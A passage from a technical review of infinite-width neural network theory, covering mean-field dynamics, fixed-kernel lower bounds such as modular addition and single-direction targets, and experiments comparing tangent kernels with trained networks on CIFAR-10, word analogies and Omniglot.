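Physicists study systems of this kind with *dynamical mean-field theory*, which they originally developed for magnetic materials with random interactions. It replaces many interacting units with one typical unit that responds to random noise and to averages over all the others. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) includes a short primer on the method. In a neural network, the randomness comes from the initial weights, which are drawn once and stay fixed as a background to training. The averages stop fluctuating as the width grows, as they do in the Master Theorem.

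Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, worked this out for deep networks. Their averages are mainly kernels. For each layer they track the feature kernel between any input at time $t$ and any other input at time $s$, and a matching kernel for the backward signals. The value that a typical unit computes for input $\mu$, before the activation function, is

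$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t ds\sum_{\alpha}\bigl[R_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+e_\alpha(s)\,\Phi_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\bigr]\,g_\alpha(s).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the feature kernel of the layer below, $e_\alpha(s)$ is the error on training input $\alpha$ at time $s$, and $g_\alpha(s)$ is the backward signal at the unit. The term $u_\mu(t)$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Phi$ that comes from the initial random weights. $R$ corrects for the backward pass using the same random matrix as the forward pass. The strength of feature learning is set by $\gamma_0$, which equals $1/c$ in the linear example's notation, so $\gamma_0=1$ corresponds to µP and $\gamma_0\to0$ to the lazy limit, where only the Gaussian term remains.

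The equation is circular because the kernels needed to describe a typical unit are themselves computed from typical units. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve it by guessing the kernels, sampling many units that obey the equation, averaging over these units to get new kernels, and repeating until the kernels stop changing. The linear example needs no guessing, because the two averages $A$ and $p$ satisfy a closed pair of equations.

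At $\gamma_0=1$, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations recover the limit that Yang and Hu derived from tensor programs. The agreement is reassuring because the equations come from a path integral, a physicist's technique, whereas tensor programs supply a proof. The sampling procedure avoids the exponential amount of computation that the exact calculation requires, but it is still demanding. With 100 training examples and 100 time points, each kernel is a 10,000 by 10,000 table, and every hidden layer needs several.

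The theory is useful mostly because it stays accurate when features change a lot. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared it with the fixed-kernel approximation, a first-order correction to that approximation, and an approximation that treats the forward and backward matrices as independent. Each failed in some regimes where the full theory still predicted the kernels. They also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR and found that, for a given $\gamma_0$, the loss and the kernels evolved the same way at every width, as expected if this multiplier determines the regime. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), which reviews later work of this type, likewise reports that a single control parameter, which it calls the effective learning rate, decides between lazy training and feature learning.

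### Letting depth or data grow as well

All these limits hold the depth, the number of examples and the training time fixed while the width grows, and each restriction can matter. For residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to what came before, *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes limits in which the number of layers $L$ also goes to infinity. Multiplying each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt L$ keeps the sum from diverging, and with a suitable extension of µP to depth, feature learning can persist at infinite depth. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) takes a mean-field limit with infinitely many attention heads in each layer, infinitely many layers and a very large number of tokens. Fixing the size of the dataset is harder to justify, because large language models train on vastly more tokens than they have units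 in a layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations assume a limit in which the width outgrows the dataset, and Huang and Deng name finite width and finite data together as the main frontier for theories of this kind.

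## What a fixed kernel cannot learn from little data

A kernel method can fit any training set if its kernel matrix is invertible, but it needs an enormous number of examples to predict some simple targets well on new inputs. Networks that learn features can need far fewer. The simplest of these targets depends only on the input's component along one unknown direction.

### One direction among many

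Let the inputs have $d$ coordinates and the target be $g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a unit vector unknown to the learner. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. One of their targets is $x_1^3-3x_1$, which depends only on the first coordinate.

Rotating all the inputs together changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them, so it leaves the tangent kernel of a fully connected network unchanged. In the lazy limit, the kernel therefore treats every direction alike throughout training. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $d^k$ examples, no kernel with this symmetry can recover the part of the target that has degree $k$ or higher. (Strictly, the bound is $d^{k-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$, as $d$ grows.)

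A counting argument shows where $d^k$ comes from. With $m$ training examples, the predictor is a weighted sum of the $m$ functions $K(x,x_j)$, so it lies in a space of at most $m$ dimensions. The polynomials of degree $k$ on the sphere that are uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree form a space of dimension

$$B(d,k)=\frac{2k+d-2}{k}\binom{k+d-3}{k-1}\approx\frac{d^k}{k!}.$$

Averaged over all rotations of such a target, an $m$-dimensional space captures at most a fraction $m/B(d,k)$ of its variance. Because the kernel and the input distribution are rotation-invariant, the expected error is the same for every $w$, so this limit also applies to any particular $w$. It holds even if the weights in the sum are chosen with knowledge of the target.

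For $d=1{,}000$ and a million examples, the limits are:

| Degree $k$ | Dimension $B(d,k)$ | Share of a degree-$k$ target that a million examples can capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit from this argument |
| 2 | 500,499 | no limit from this argument |
| 3 | 167,166,000 | at most 0.6% |
| 4 | about 42 billion | at most 0.002% |

The target $x_1^3-3x_1$ is almost entirely of degree 3 in this sense, so a million examples are nearly useless for learning it with this kind of kernel. By the theorem, learning it requires around $d^3$ examples, or a billion, up to constants and logarithms.

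Width imposes a similar limit on a linearised network, even with unlimited data. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), if the width is between $d^{k-1}$ and $d^k$ and not too close to either, training only the linearised hidden layer gives the best degree-$k$ polynomial approximation to the target. At $d=1{,}000$, a network with 100,000 units can therefore learn only the best quadratic approximation.

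Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated a linearised network in 30 and 50 dimensions, with the sum of $x_i^3-3x_i$ over all coordinates as the target. The network did no better than predicting a constant. They then used their knowledge of the target to point the hidden weights along the coordinate axes, and trained only the output weights. These features were also frozen, but they pointed in useful directions, and the error fell well below that of the constant prediction.

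### Finding the direction by training

To learn the target $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, a network that can train its hidden weights only needs to find $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that a network with one hidden unit, trained by gradient descent on the squared error, learns this target from about $d\log d$ examples, with a remaining error of order $(d\log d)/m$. The proof assumes that the unit uses the target's activation function $\sigma$ and that $\sigma$ meets some technical conditions.

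To compare the two methods on one target, let $\sigma$ be a very steep sigmoid, close to a jump from $-1$ to $1$, and suppose it meets those conditions. Its linear part accounts for about 64% of its variance, and the rest has degree 3 or higher. At $d=1{,}000$, a rotation-invariant kernel with a million examples would therefore leave about 36% of the variance unexplained. Since $d\log d$ is about 6,900, the trained unit with the same examples would have an error of about 0.007 times a constant that the bound does not specify.

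The bound for the single unit does not cover the pure cubic, so its 6,900 examples should not be compared with the billion for the cubic. A random initial weight vector $w_0$ of length 1 has an inner product with $w$ of only about $1/\sqrt d$. For Gaussian inputs, the average gradient of a unit on the cubic has a component along $w$ proportional to $(w_0\cdot w)^2$, or about 0.001. With the sigmoid target, this component is of order 1. Sampling noise hides the weaker signal much more easily, so the network needs more examples to find $w$.

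In 2019 there was no general proof that gradient descent learns targets that depend on several directions. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) gives a proof for a fully trained two-layer network when the target is the sum of a low-degree polynomial and a sparse polynomial. Other researchers have proved that learned features have an advantage over fixed ones when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends on one or several directions, and when the target is the parity of a few unknown bits.

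### Recent separation results

All of those guarantees are for particular input distributions. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved one that holds for every distribution, which settled an open question that Feldman and colleagues raised the same year.

The inputs consist of $q$ blocks of $q^2$ bits. Each block has an unknown rule, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 5 is off", and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Any fixed set of features on which a linear classifier can represent all such targets must have at least $2^{cq}$ members, for some constant $c>0$. A two-layer ReLU network learns the targets to classification error $\varepsilon$ with a total computation of at most

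$$\exp\!\bigl(O(q^{2/3}\log^2(q/\varepsilon))\bigr).$$

The algorithm takes one step on the hidden weights, using only the sign of each gradient entry. It then freezes them and trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent. During the first step, it adds random noise to the hidden biases, which leaves a few units active on only a handful of positive examples. The network receives each bit and its negation as inputs. For each of these few units, the step adds 1 to the weight of every input that is on in at least one of those examples and leaves the other weights near zero.

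If all of those examples satisfy a block's rule, every input that would indicate a violation is off in all of them. After the step, the unit therefore counts violations of the rule, along with some irrelevant inputs. Combinations of these counters, which the network learned from the data in a single step, can determine whether the block satisfies its rule.

This result compares computation with the number of features, not the number of examples each method needs. It also requires the added noise, and each hidden unit takes input from only one block, which builds part of the solution into the architecture. Ignoring constants and $\varepsilon$, the exponent $q^{2/3}\log^2 q$ falls below $q$ only when there are more than about 20 million blocks. Barzilai shows that fixed features cannot always match learned ones efficiently, but the proof gives no practical estimate of the gap.

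*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compares two-layer networks with Recursive Feature Machines, a kernel method that adapts to the data. It repeatedly fits a kernel predictor and then gives more weight to the input directions on which the predictor depends most. The data form $K$ clusters, and the target depends on a different direction in each. The error of a two-layer network fitted under a constraint on its weights vanishes with a number of examples polynomial in $K$, but the error of the adaptive kernel does not vanish when the number of examples is any fixed power of $K$.

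The network can devote separate units to separate clusters, while the kernel method applies the same weighting of the input directions everywhere. All $K$ predictive directions matter equally when averaged over the clusters, so there is no reason for that weighting to favour any of them over the others. The proof of the network's guarantee relies on the existence of specialised units but does not show that gradient descent finds them.

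### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with $p=12$, the sum of 9 and 5 is 2. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that are trained on part of the addition table and must predict the rest. Each input number is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which doesn't indicate that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

Relabelling the numbers does not change the kernel of such a network, so the kernel depends only on whether two pairs share their first number, their second number, both or neither. Suppose that $p=47$ and the network has to add 5 and 2. The pair $(3,4)$ has the same sum but shares no number with $(5,2)$ in the same position, so the kernel gives it the same value as any unrelated pair. The examples that share a number with $(5,2)$ in the same position all have sums other than 7. Kernel regression can at best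 work by elimination, as in a sudoku, which requires seeing a large part of the addition table.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that any kernel method with this symmetry, if trained on fewer than $Cp^2$ of the $p^2$ pairs for some constant $C$, has an expected squared error at least half that of always predicting zero. They studied a second version in which the network also receives a proposed answer $c$, and must output $p$ if it is right and 0 otherwise. This version has $p^3$ possible inputs, and the threshold is $Cp^3$. The proof again relies on counting dimensions. The method has to do equally well on every relabelled addition table, and a space with one dimension per example cannot approximate all of them well.

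Gradient descent on the full network has the same symmetry, so the symmetry alone does not prevent learning. Unlike a fixed kernel, the trained network can adapt its features to the examples.

Periodic features solve the problem. For a whole number $k$, let $\theta=2\pi k/p$, and suppose that hidden units square their inputs, as they do in the two-layer networks of Mohamadi and colleagues. Two units give

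$$(\cos\theta a+\cos\theta b)^2-(\cos\theta a-\cos\theta b)^2=4\cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b,$$

and two more give the same expression with sines. Subtracting one from the other leaves $4\cos\theta(a+b)$, which depends only on the sum. Another four units produce $4\sin\theta(a+b)$. The output weights can combine these into $\cos\theta(a+b-c)$, and adding up all the frequencies gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}=\begin{cases}p&\text{if } a+b\equiv c \pmod p\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

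So $8p$ hidden units compute the whole table exactly. Combinations of these units take the same value for $(3,4)$ and $(5,2)$, a similarity that the fixed kernel lacks. Nanda and colleagues had found sines and cosines of this kind by reverse-engineering a trained transformer. Other trained networks may arrange them differently, and Mohamadi and colleagues report that gradient descent did not seem to reach a similar solution that Gromov had proposed.

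Their upper bounds apply to networks that fit the training data with small weights. When the input includes a proposed answer, about $p^2$ of the $p^3$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a small error if the largest weight is near the smallest value that allows a perfect fit. When the network predicts the sum directly, about $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ pairs are enough if it separates the right answer from the others by a large margin relative to its largest weight.

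| Task | Possible inputs | Fixed kernel needs at least | Small-weight network needs at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed answer | $p^3$ | order $p^3$ | order $p^2$, with logarithms |
| Predict the sum | $p^2$ | order $p^2$ | order $p^{5/3}$, with logarithms |

The two columns in the second row are not fully comparable because the lower bound is on squared error and the upper bound is on classification mistakes. A predictor can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a lower bound on classification mistakes as an open problem.

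The upper bounds also don't prove that training finds such networks. Experiments suggest that it does, at least with a small penalty on the largest weight. In the version with a proposed answer, the experiments used $2p^{2.25}$ training examples, or about 11,600 of the 103,823 inputs at $p=47$. At this size the theorem's factor of $\log^3 m$ is about 820, while $p^3$ is only 47 times $p^2$, so the bound is useless and the evidence that the network generalises comes from the experiments.

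Those networks reached perfect training accuracy long before they did well on new inputs, a delay known as grokking. The tangent kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. Starting from smaller weights removed the delay but slowed training. A one-layer transformer showed the same late change in its kernel. This fits the theory well, since a lazy network can memorise its examples but cannot fill in the rest of the table.

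### Pretraining in the lazy limit

Practitioners often pretrain a network on one task and then fine-tune it on another with less data. In a common version, they discard the output layer, freeze the hidden layers and train a new readout. In the lazy limit, pretraining gives this method no advantage over starting from an untrained network, because it leaves the feature kernel unchanged.

Yang and Hu state that pretraining is futile in the fixed-kernel limit even if fine-tuning adjusts every layer or a new deep network replaces the readout. Pretraining leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, and replacing the readout discards what the old one learned. Pretraining does make small changes to the hidden layer, but they lie along directions tied to the old readout weights, so their effect through new, independent random weights averages to zero as the width grows.

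The exception is when the network keeps its old readout, which Yang and Hu call adaptation. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained function instead of a random one, so the kernel only has to fit the difference between that function and the new targets. This helps if the difference is small.

In the three-point example from the beginning, the kernel is 0.5 between inputs 0 and 1, and 0 between inputs 0 and 2. Suppose pretraining has fitted the targets 1, 2 and 2 at inputs 0, 1 and 2, and the second task provides one example, at input 0. Training from scratch starts from the zero function.

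| Second task | Input | True value | From scratch | From the pretrained function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All targets raised by 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 2.05 |
| | 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2 |
| All targets with the sign flipped | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Pretraining greatly helps with the nearly identical task but makes the sign-flipped task harder. A network that had learned useful features could handle the flipped task by reversing its readout. More generally, if two targets have mean zero and equal variance, starting from the first reduces the initial squared error on the second only if their correlation is above 0.5. Two tasks can depend on the same features and still be uncorrelated.

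Learned features can also harm transfer. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* shows that when feature learning during pretraining is extremely strong, the hidden layer of a linear two-layer network ends up representing only one input direction, $v$. If that layer is then frozen, a new readout can use only $v\cdot x$. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the readout would explain at most 25% of the target's variance in a second linear task whose direction is at 60 degrees to $v$, however much data there is. At 90 degrees it would explain none, whereas a lazy network's frozen features would still contain the missing direction.

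### Targets that suit a fixed kernel

Any single target can be learned easily with the right kernel. A kernel that compares only $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ would need few examples to learn a smooth function of $w\cdot x$, and one that compares sums modulo $p$ would complete the addition table after one example of each sum. But choosing either kernel requires already knowing what the learner is supposed to discover. The lower bounds rule out a single kernel that works for every direction or every relabelling. They apply only to kernels chosen before seeing the data, because any learning algorithm is a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training set, as Mohamadi and colleagues note.

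Some targets also contain little that a generic kernel would miss. For example, the linear and quadratic parts of a single ReLU unit account for about 97% of its variance. At $d=1{,}000$, a suitable kernel could learn these parts from somewhat more than a million examples, and learning features could then capture at most the remaining 3% of the variance.

The uniform distribution on a sphere is especially hard for kernels because the inputs vary equally in every direction. Real inputs such as photographs have much more structure. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie close to a subspace with only $d_1$ dimensions, the resources that random features require may depend on $d_1$ instead of $d$. With $d_1=10$, the dimension $B(d_1,3)$ is 210, compared with 167 million at $d=1{,}000$.

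The architecture can provide a suitable kernel too. Favero showed that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the data needed as inputs get larger, when the target combines functions of small patches of the input. The convolutional kernel suits such local targets because it already compares images patch by patch. The rotation-invariant bound does not apply to this kernel, because rotating the space of all pixel values would mix distant pixels.

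Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that an infinitely wide lazy network doesn't need to learn features, because it can select the relevant ones from its infinite frozen collection. This is consistent with the lower bounds. The collection may well contain the right features, but a kernel method must still find them from the data, which can take $d^k$ examples if the kernel is rotation-invariant. Sernau proposes a different infinite-width limit based on Adam-like updates, and reports that it closes the performance gap with finite networks. The counting argument may not cover such updates, because they need not produce a weighted sum of one fixed function per example. He also found that tangent-kernel models did worse than finite networks whose feature learning he had disabled, so an accuracy gap between tangent-kernel models and finite networks is not by itself evidence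 that learned features made the difference.

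## Experiments comparing infinite-width kernels with trained networks

Theorists chose the target functions in those proofs because fixed kernels handle them badly, so kernels may do better on photographs or English text. Researchers have compared the exact kernels with trained networks on such data since 2019, but most of the comparisons were done by 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

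### Exact kernels on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Researchers had believed that the exact kernel of a convolutional network with pooling was infeasible to compute for a dataset of this size, so they estimated it from finite random networks. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave an exact algorithm for ReLU networks and ran it on the whole dataset. The estimates had understated the kernels' accuracy. Even on two of the classes, airplanes and cars, a kernel built from the gradients of a finite network could be 5 percentage points less accurate than the exact one.

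They compared each tangent kernel with a trained network of the same depth and 1,024 channels per layer. Both used squared error, and neither used batch normalisation, weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). The test accuracies were:

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
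| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, about 10 points above the previous record for a fixed kernel and 6 points below the best network. Without pooling, the kernel beat the network at three of the five depths. The three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data, so optimisation failure explains part of its deficit. The two methods differed more clearly in how depth affected them. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points, while the kernel's accuracy stayed within a range of 2 points.

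Pooling added 11 points to the best kernel and 8 to the best network. A kernel with pooling scores two images as similar when they contain similar patches, even in different places, which helps in recognising a cat anywhere in the picture. The architecture determines this similarity measure before any labels are used.

Arora and colleagues inferred from the 6-point gap that finite width has benefits, but their small output multiplier could also have moved their networks away from the kernel regime. They multiplied the output by 0.05 to keep it small at initialization. With 1,024 units and the NTK parametrization, this gives $c=0.05\times\sqrt{1024}=1.6$ in the notation of the earlier linear example, where the feature kernel of $x_1$ would then rise by 18% during training. The 18% figure does not carry over to a deep convolutional network, but a smaller output multiplier makes training less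 lazy there too.

### Changing one thing at a time

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader comparison on CIFAR-10. They used a fully connected network with 3 layers of width 2,048 and two convolutional networks with 8 layers of 512 channels, one with pooling and one without. They trained a basic version of each network on squared error with a small, constant learning rate and no regularisation, then added common training practices one by one and in combination.

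The kernels had one advantage in the basic comparison. Lee and colleagues added a tuned constant to the diagonal of each kernel matrix, so the predictor did not have to fit every training label exactly. They found that this works much like stopping training early, which the basic networks did not do.

| Architecture | Basic comparison | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | kernel ahead | averaging the outputs of several networks brought them level |
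| Convolutional, no pooling | kernel ahead | weight decay with early stopping put the network ahead |
| Convolutional, pooling | network ahead | preprocessing brought the kernel to within 1 to 2 points |

Kernels had their strongest result against fully connected networks, which they outperformed even when the networks were trained with a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping. Only averaging the outputs of networks with different initialisations closed the gap. A single trained network's output depends partly on its random initial weights, whereas the kernel predictor is already an average over initialisations, so Lee and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this randomness. Any features the individual fully connected networks learned were therefore not enough for them to outperform a kernel with fixed features.

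For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay alone was not enough, but combining it with early stopping added another 10 to 15 points. Which method performs better can therefore depend on common training choices like these. Weight decay also breaks the correspondence with the fixed kernel at any width.

Regularised ZCA whitening, a preprocessing step, helped the pooled kernel nearly match a single pooled network, though averages over several pooled networks still performed much better than the best kernels. Whitening rescales the input so that its directions of variation have more nearly equal variance, while keeping the result close to the original image. This changes which images the kernel treats as similar, but the change was chosen by hand in advance, not learned from the labels.

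For all three architectures, the most accurate fixed kernel was the NNGP, which corresponds to a wide random network in which only the readout is trained. The tangent kernel (NTK) adds the contributions from training the hidden layers, and on these image tasks these contributions usually lowered accuracy. Lazy training of the hidden layers is therefore a poor explanation for the success of ordinary networks on such tasks.

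They also found that sharing filters across positions improved convolutional networks only when the networks were narrow and far from the kernel regime, where the kernel theory stops applying. People usually credit this improvement to convolution's built-in symmetry. The finding agrees with the earlier calculation for untrained networks, in which filter sharing without pooling has no effect on the infinite-width Gaussian process.

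Linearising a finite network is a worse test of the lazy limit than computing the limit's kernel exactly. After more than 10 million training steps, the linearised version of the pooled network still fitted less than 90% of its training images and reached about 70% accuracy on test images, below both the exact kernel and the ordinary network. Pooling makes the linear problem worse conditioned by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in an image, so gradient descent converges very slowly along some directions, a problem that solving the kernel exactly avoids.

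### Costs and later kernels

Finding the exact solution takes a lot of computation. Computing the pooled network's kernel requires comparing every pixel position in each image with every position in every other image, which took Lee and colleagues around 1,200 GPU hours for CIFAR-10. They needed 64-bit numbers because rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic spoiled the pooled kernels at around 10,000 images. The kernel matrix has one entry for every pair of examples, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. Golikov and colleagues estimate that the direct approach is limited to around 10,000 examples without major optimisations.

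Researchers have also designed kernels for accuracy instead of copying them from existing networks. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) reports a kernel that reached 87.9% accuracy, while a finite ReLU network reached about 83% at best. But the paper aimed to find good kernel architectures, not to get the most out of the finite network. Another family, the Myrtle kernels of Shankar and colleagues, was less accurate than the corresponding finite networks. The 2021 paper suggests that deeper convolutional networks may gain more from adapting their representations to the data.

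### Where lazy training wins

Geiger, Petrini and colleagues found that lazy training can be more accurate than feature learning in fully connected image classifiers, while convolutional networks do better when they learn features. Lee and colleagues found the same dependence on architecture. Feature learning improves predictions only if the changes that reduce error on the training images also reduce it on new ones. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it may be more likely than a convolutional network to adapt to chance patterns in its training set.

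Very small datasets also favour kernels. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional tangent kernels with ResNet-34, a standard network with 34 layers, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. The best kernel had 14 convolutional layers:

| Training images | ResNet-34 | 14-layer kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59% | 15.33% |
| 320 | 33.15% | 36.57% |
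| 640 | 41.66% | 42.63% |

With 10 images, the kernel and ResNet-34 are both barely above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, and the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between subsets. The kernel's lead at 320 images is more convincing, but at 1,280 images ResNet-34 can do better. ResNet-34 is also not the finite-width version of this kernel, so the experiment is more useful for choosing a method for a small dataset than for isolating the effect of feature learning.

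### What equal accuracy implies

If a kernel matches a network's accuracy on a task, that accuracy is achievable without learned features, so the network's score is not evidence that it learned any. The fully connected results on CIFAR-10 are a good example.

A network that matches a kernel's accuracy does not necessarily behave like the kernel, because accuracy measures only how often a classifier is right. Two classifiers that each get 77% of the test images right could both be right on as few as 54% of them, if they never fail on the same image.

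Networks with identical outputs can still differ in the features they learned. In the earlier linear example, the trained network computes the same function on every mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for any multiplier $c$, yet its feature kernel changes substantially when $c=1$ and hardly at all when $c=100$. Testing the outputs on these inputs cannot distinguish the two networks. We could distinguish them by fitting a new readout to each hidden layer from a few examples of a second task, because the networks differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

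An accuracy gap between a kernel and a trained network is also ambiguous, because it may come from slow optimisation, the randomness of a single initialisation or weight decay, all of which made a difference in the experiments above. Tests that reuse the hidden layer for a new task are therefore more informative about features than more precise accuracy comparisons on CIFAR-10.

### Word analogies

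Word2Vec is an early method for learning a vector for each word from ordinary text. A network receives the average of the words surrounding a gap and learns to predict the missing word. The vector for a word is the hidden layer's response to that word alone. A standard test uses these vectors to solve analogies. To find the word that relates to "queen" as "man" does to "woman", one picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the vector for "man" minus "woman" plus "queen".

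Yang and Hu trained networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity on two collections of Wikipedia text. The smaller one, text8, has 71,291 distinct words, and the larger one, fil9, has 142,276. They scored the percentage of analogies that each network solved:

| Text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | µP limit | NTK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

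The zeros come from a calculation. The hidden layer in the NTK limit does not distinguish related words from unrelated ones, so the answer to an analogy is a random choice from the vocabulary, excluding the three words in the question. For text8, that choice is right about 0.0014% of the time.

The choice of test produces much of this striking difference. The analogies depend only on the hidden layer, so a network whose hidden layer stays frozen must fail them, however well it predicts missing words. The score of zero also applies only to word vectors as people normally use them. Subtracting each word's initial vector leaves tiny changes that might solve some analogies, because words with similar uses have similar contexts.

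### Recognising new characters

Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In Yang and Hu's version of the task, a network receives one drawing of each of five unfamiliar characters and must then identify a second drawing of each. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The networks were pretrained with MAML, which looks for initial weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. MAML repeatedly draws a small task, takes a gradient step on its training examples, and measures the error on its test examples. It then uses the gradient of that error to improve the initial weights. At test time, the network took 20 gradient steps on the training examples of a new task.

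The kernel limit of a linear network with one hidden layer reached 41.7% accuracy. A finite version with only eight hidden units reached 64.5%, and accuracy rose with width towards that of the µP limit. The µP limit was also clearly more accurate than the kernels of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so feature learning raised accuracy more on this task than adding a nonlinearity did.

The comparison is unusually clean because both linear models can compute only linear functions of the pixels and differ in how they learn from the five drawings. The kernel compares two drawings $x$ and $x'$ by the inner product of their pixels, $x\cdot x'$. The network's hidden layer, with weights $U$, compares them by $(Ux)\cdot(Ux')$, and pretraining can change $U$ so that drawings of the same character by different people become more similar. A correction from one drawing then carries over to new drawings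 of the same character.

Pretraining could help the kernel too, because the network keeps its old readout, as in the adaptation setting described earlier. But a pretrained function has limited use as a starting point when every task has five new characters, and the kernel was still more than 20 points behind.

Yang and Hu used such simple networks because the µP limit requires a lot of computation. Their comparison includes no convolutional kernels, although pooling alone made a difference of 11 points on CIFAR-10. It therefore shows that feature learning greatly benefits shallow networks on Omniglot, but not how much of that benefit would remain against a kernel better suited to images.

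In Yang and Hu's experiments, the infinitely wide network was the most accurate, whereas Arora and colleagues had concluded that finite width is beneficial. The scaling explains this apparent conflict, because Yang and Hu's wide networks used µP and could still learn features.

### How error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead because the better method may change with size, as it did between 640 and 1,280 images. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how the test error falls as the number of training examples $m$ grows. In many settings the error roughly follows a power law, $\text{error}\approx a\,m^{-\beta}$, in which a larger exponent $\beta$ means that the error falls faster as $m$ grows.

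Vyas and colleagues' main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that a generative model produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network that starts with 64 channels, along with its infinite-width NTK and its empirical NTK, the kernel computed from the finite network's gradients at initialisation. All three used the same optimiser and the NTK parametrization, so they would coincide at infinite width. They also froze the network's gradient kernel after the network had trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images, and measured how well that kernel learned from different amounts of data. The last column of the table below is calculated from the exponents.

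| Model | Exponent $\beta$ | Share of error left after 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 24% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 37% |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 43% |
| Kernel taken after 16,000 images | 0.103 | 62% |
| Kernel taken after 64,000 images | 0.097 | 64% |

Halving the error takes about 10 times more data for the network and 26 times more for the infinite-width kernel. If these power laws continue, the kernel will need an ever larger multiple of the network's data to reach the same error, so the difference in accuracy is not a fixed number of points that better preprocessing could make up.

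The network's advantage held across widths and learning rates. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024, and it ranged from 0.262 when the learning rate was ten times smaller to 0.333 when it was three times larger. The advantage also held without early stopping, where the network's exponent was 0.292 and the infinite-width kernel's was 0.219.

In the bottom two rows of the table, the kernel taken after 64,000 images has a lower exponent than the one taken after 16,000, yet it performed better. The exponent measures how quickly the error falls with more data, not how low the error is. A kernel from a trained network already contains much of what the labels can teach, so its error starts low and additional examples reduce it slowly. When Vyas and colleagues fitted such kernels to only 500 examples, the error kept falling as they increased the number of images the network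 had trained on before they took the kernel, up to about a million.

Vyas and colleagues then used a different kernel for each dataset size. They trained the network on a given number of examples, took the trained network's kernel, and fitted it to the same examples. The kernel's accuracy was close to the network's at every size. Kernel regression can therefore account for the network's predictions in this setting, provided that the kernel comes from the trained network. The initial kernel lacks the changes that occur during training, and no kernel taken at a single stopping point included enough of them to reproduce the network's exponent.

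Some theories let the NTK change during training but hold constant its higher-order analogues, which are built from higher derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Vyas and colleagues found that this extension of the fixed NTK did not match the network's performance either.

They also looked for the width beyond which a network gets worse. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then moved it back towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The decline was clearer in a five-layer network with up to 4,096 channels, trained on 1,000 photographs of house numbers to tell odd digits from even ones. Lee and colleagues had mostly seen accuracy rise with width, and had found an intermediate width to be best only for the convolutional network without pooling. The decline may therefore appear only when the width is very large relative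 to the amount of data. The fixed-kernel theory applies when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, but practical networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have units in a layer.

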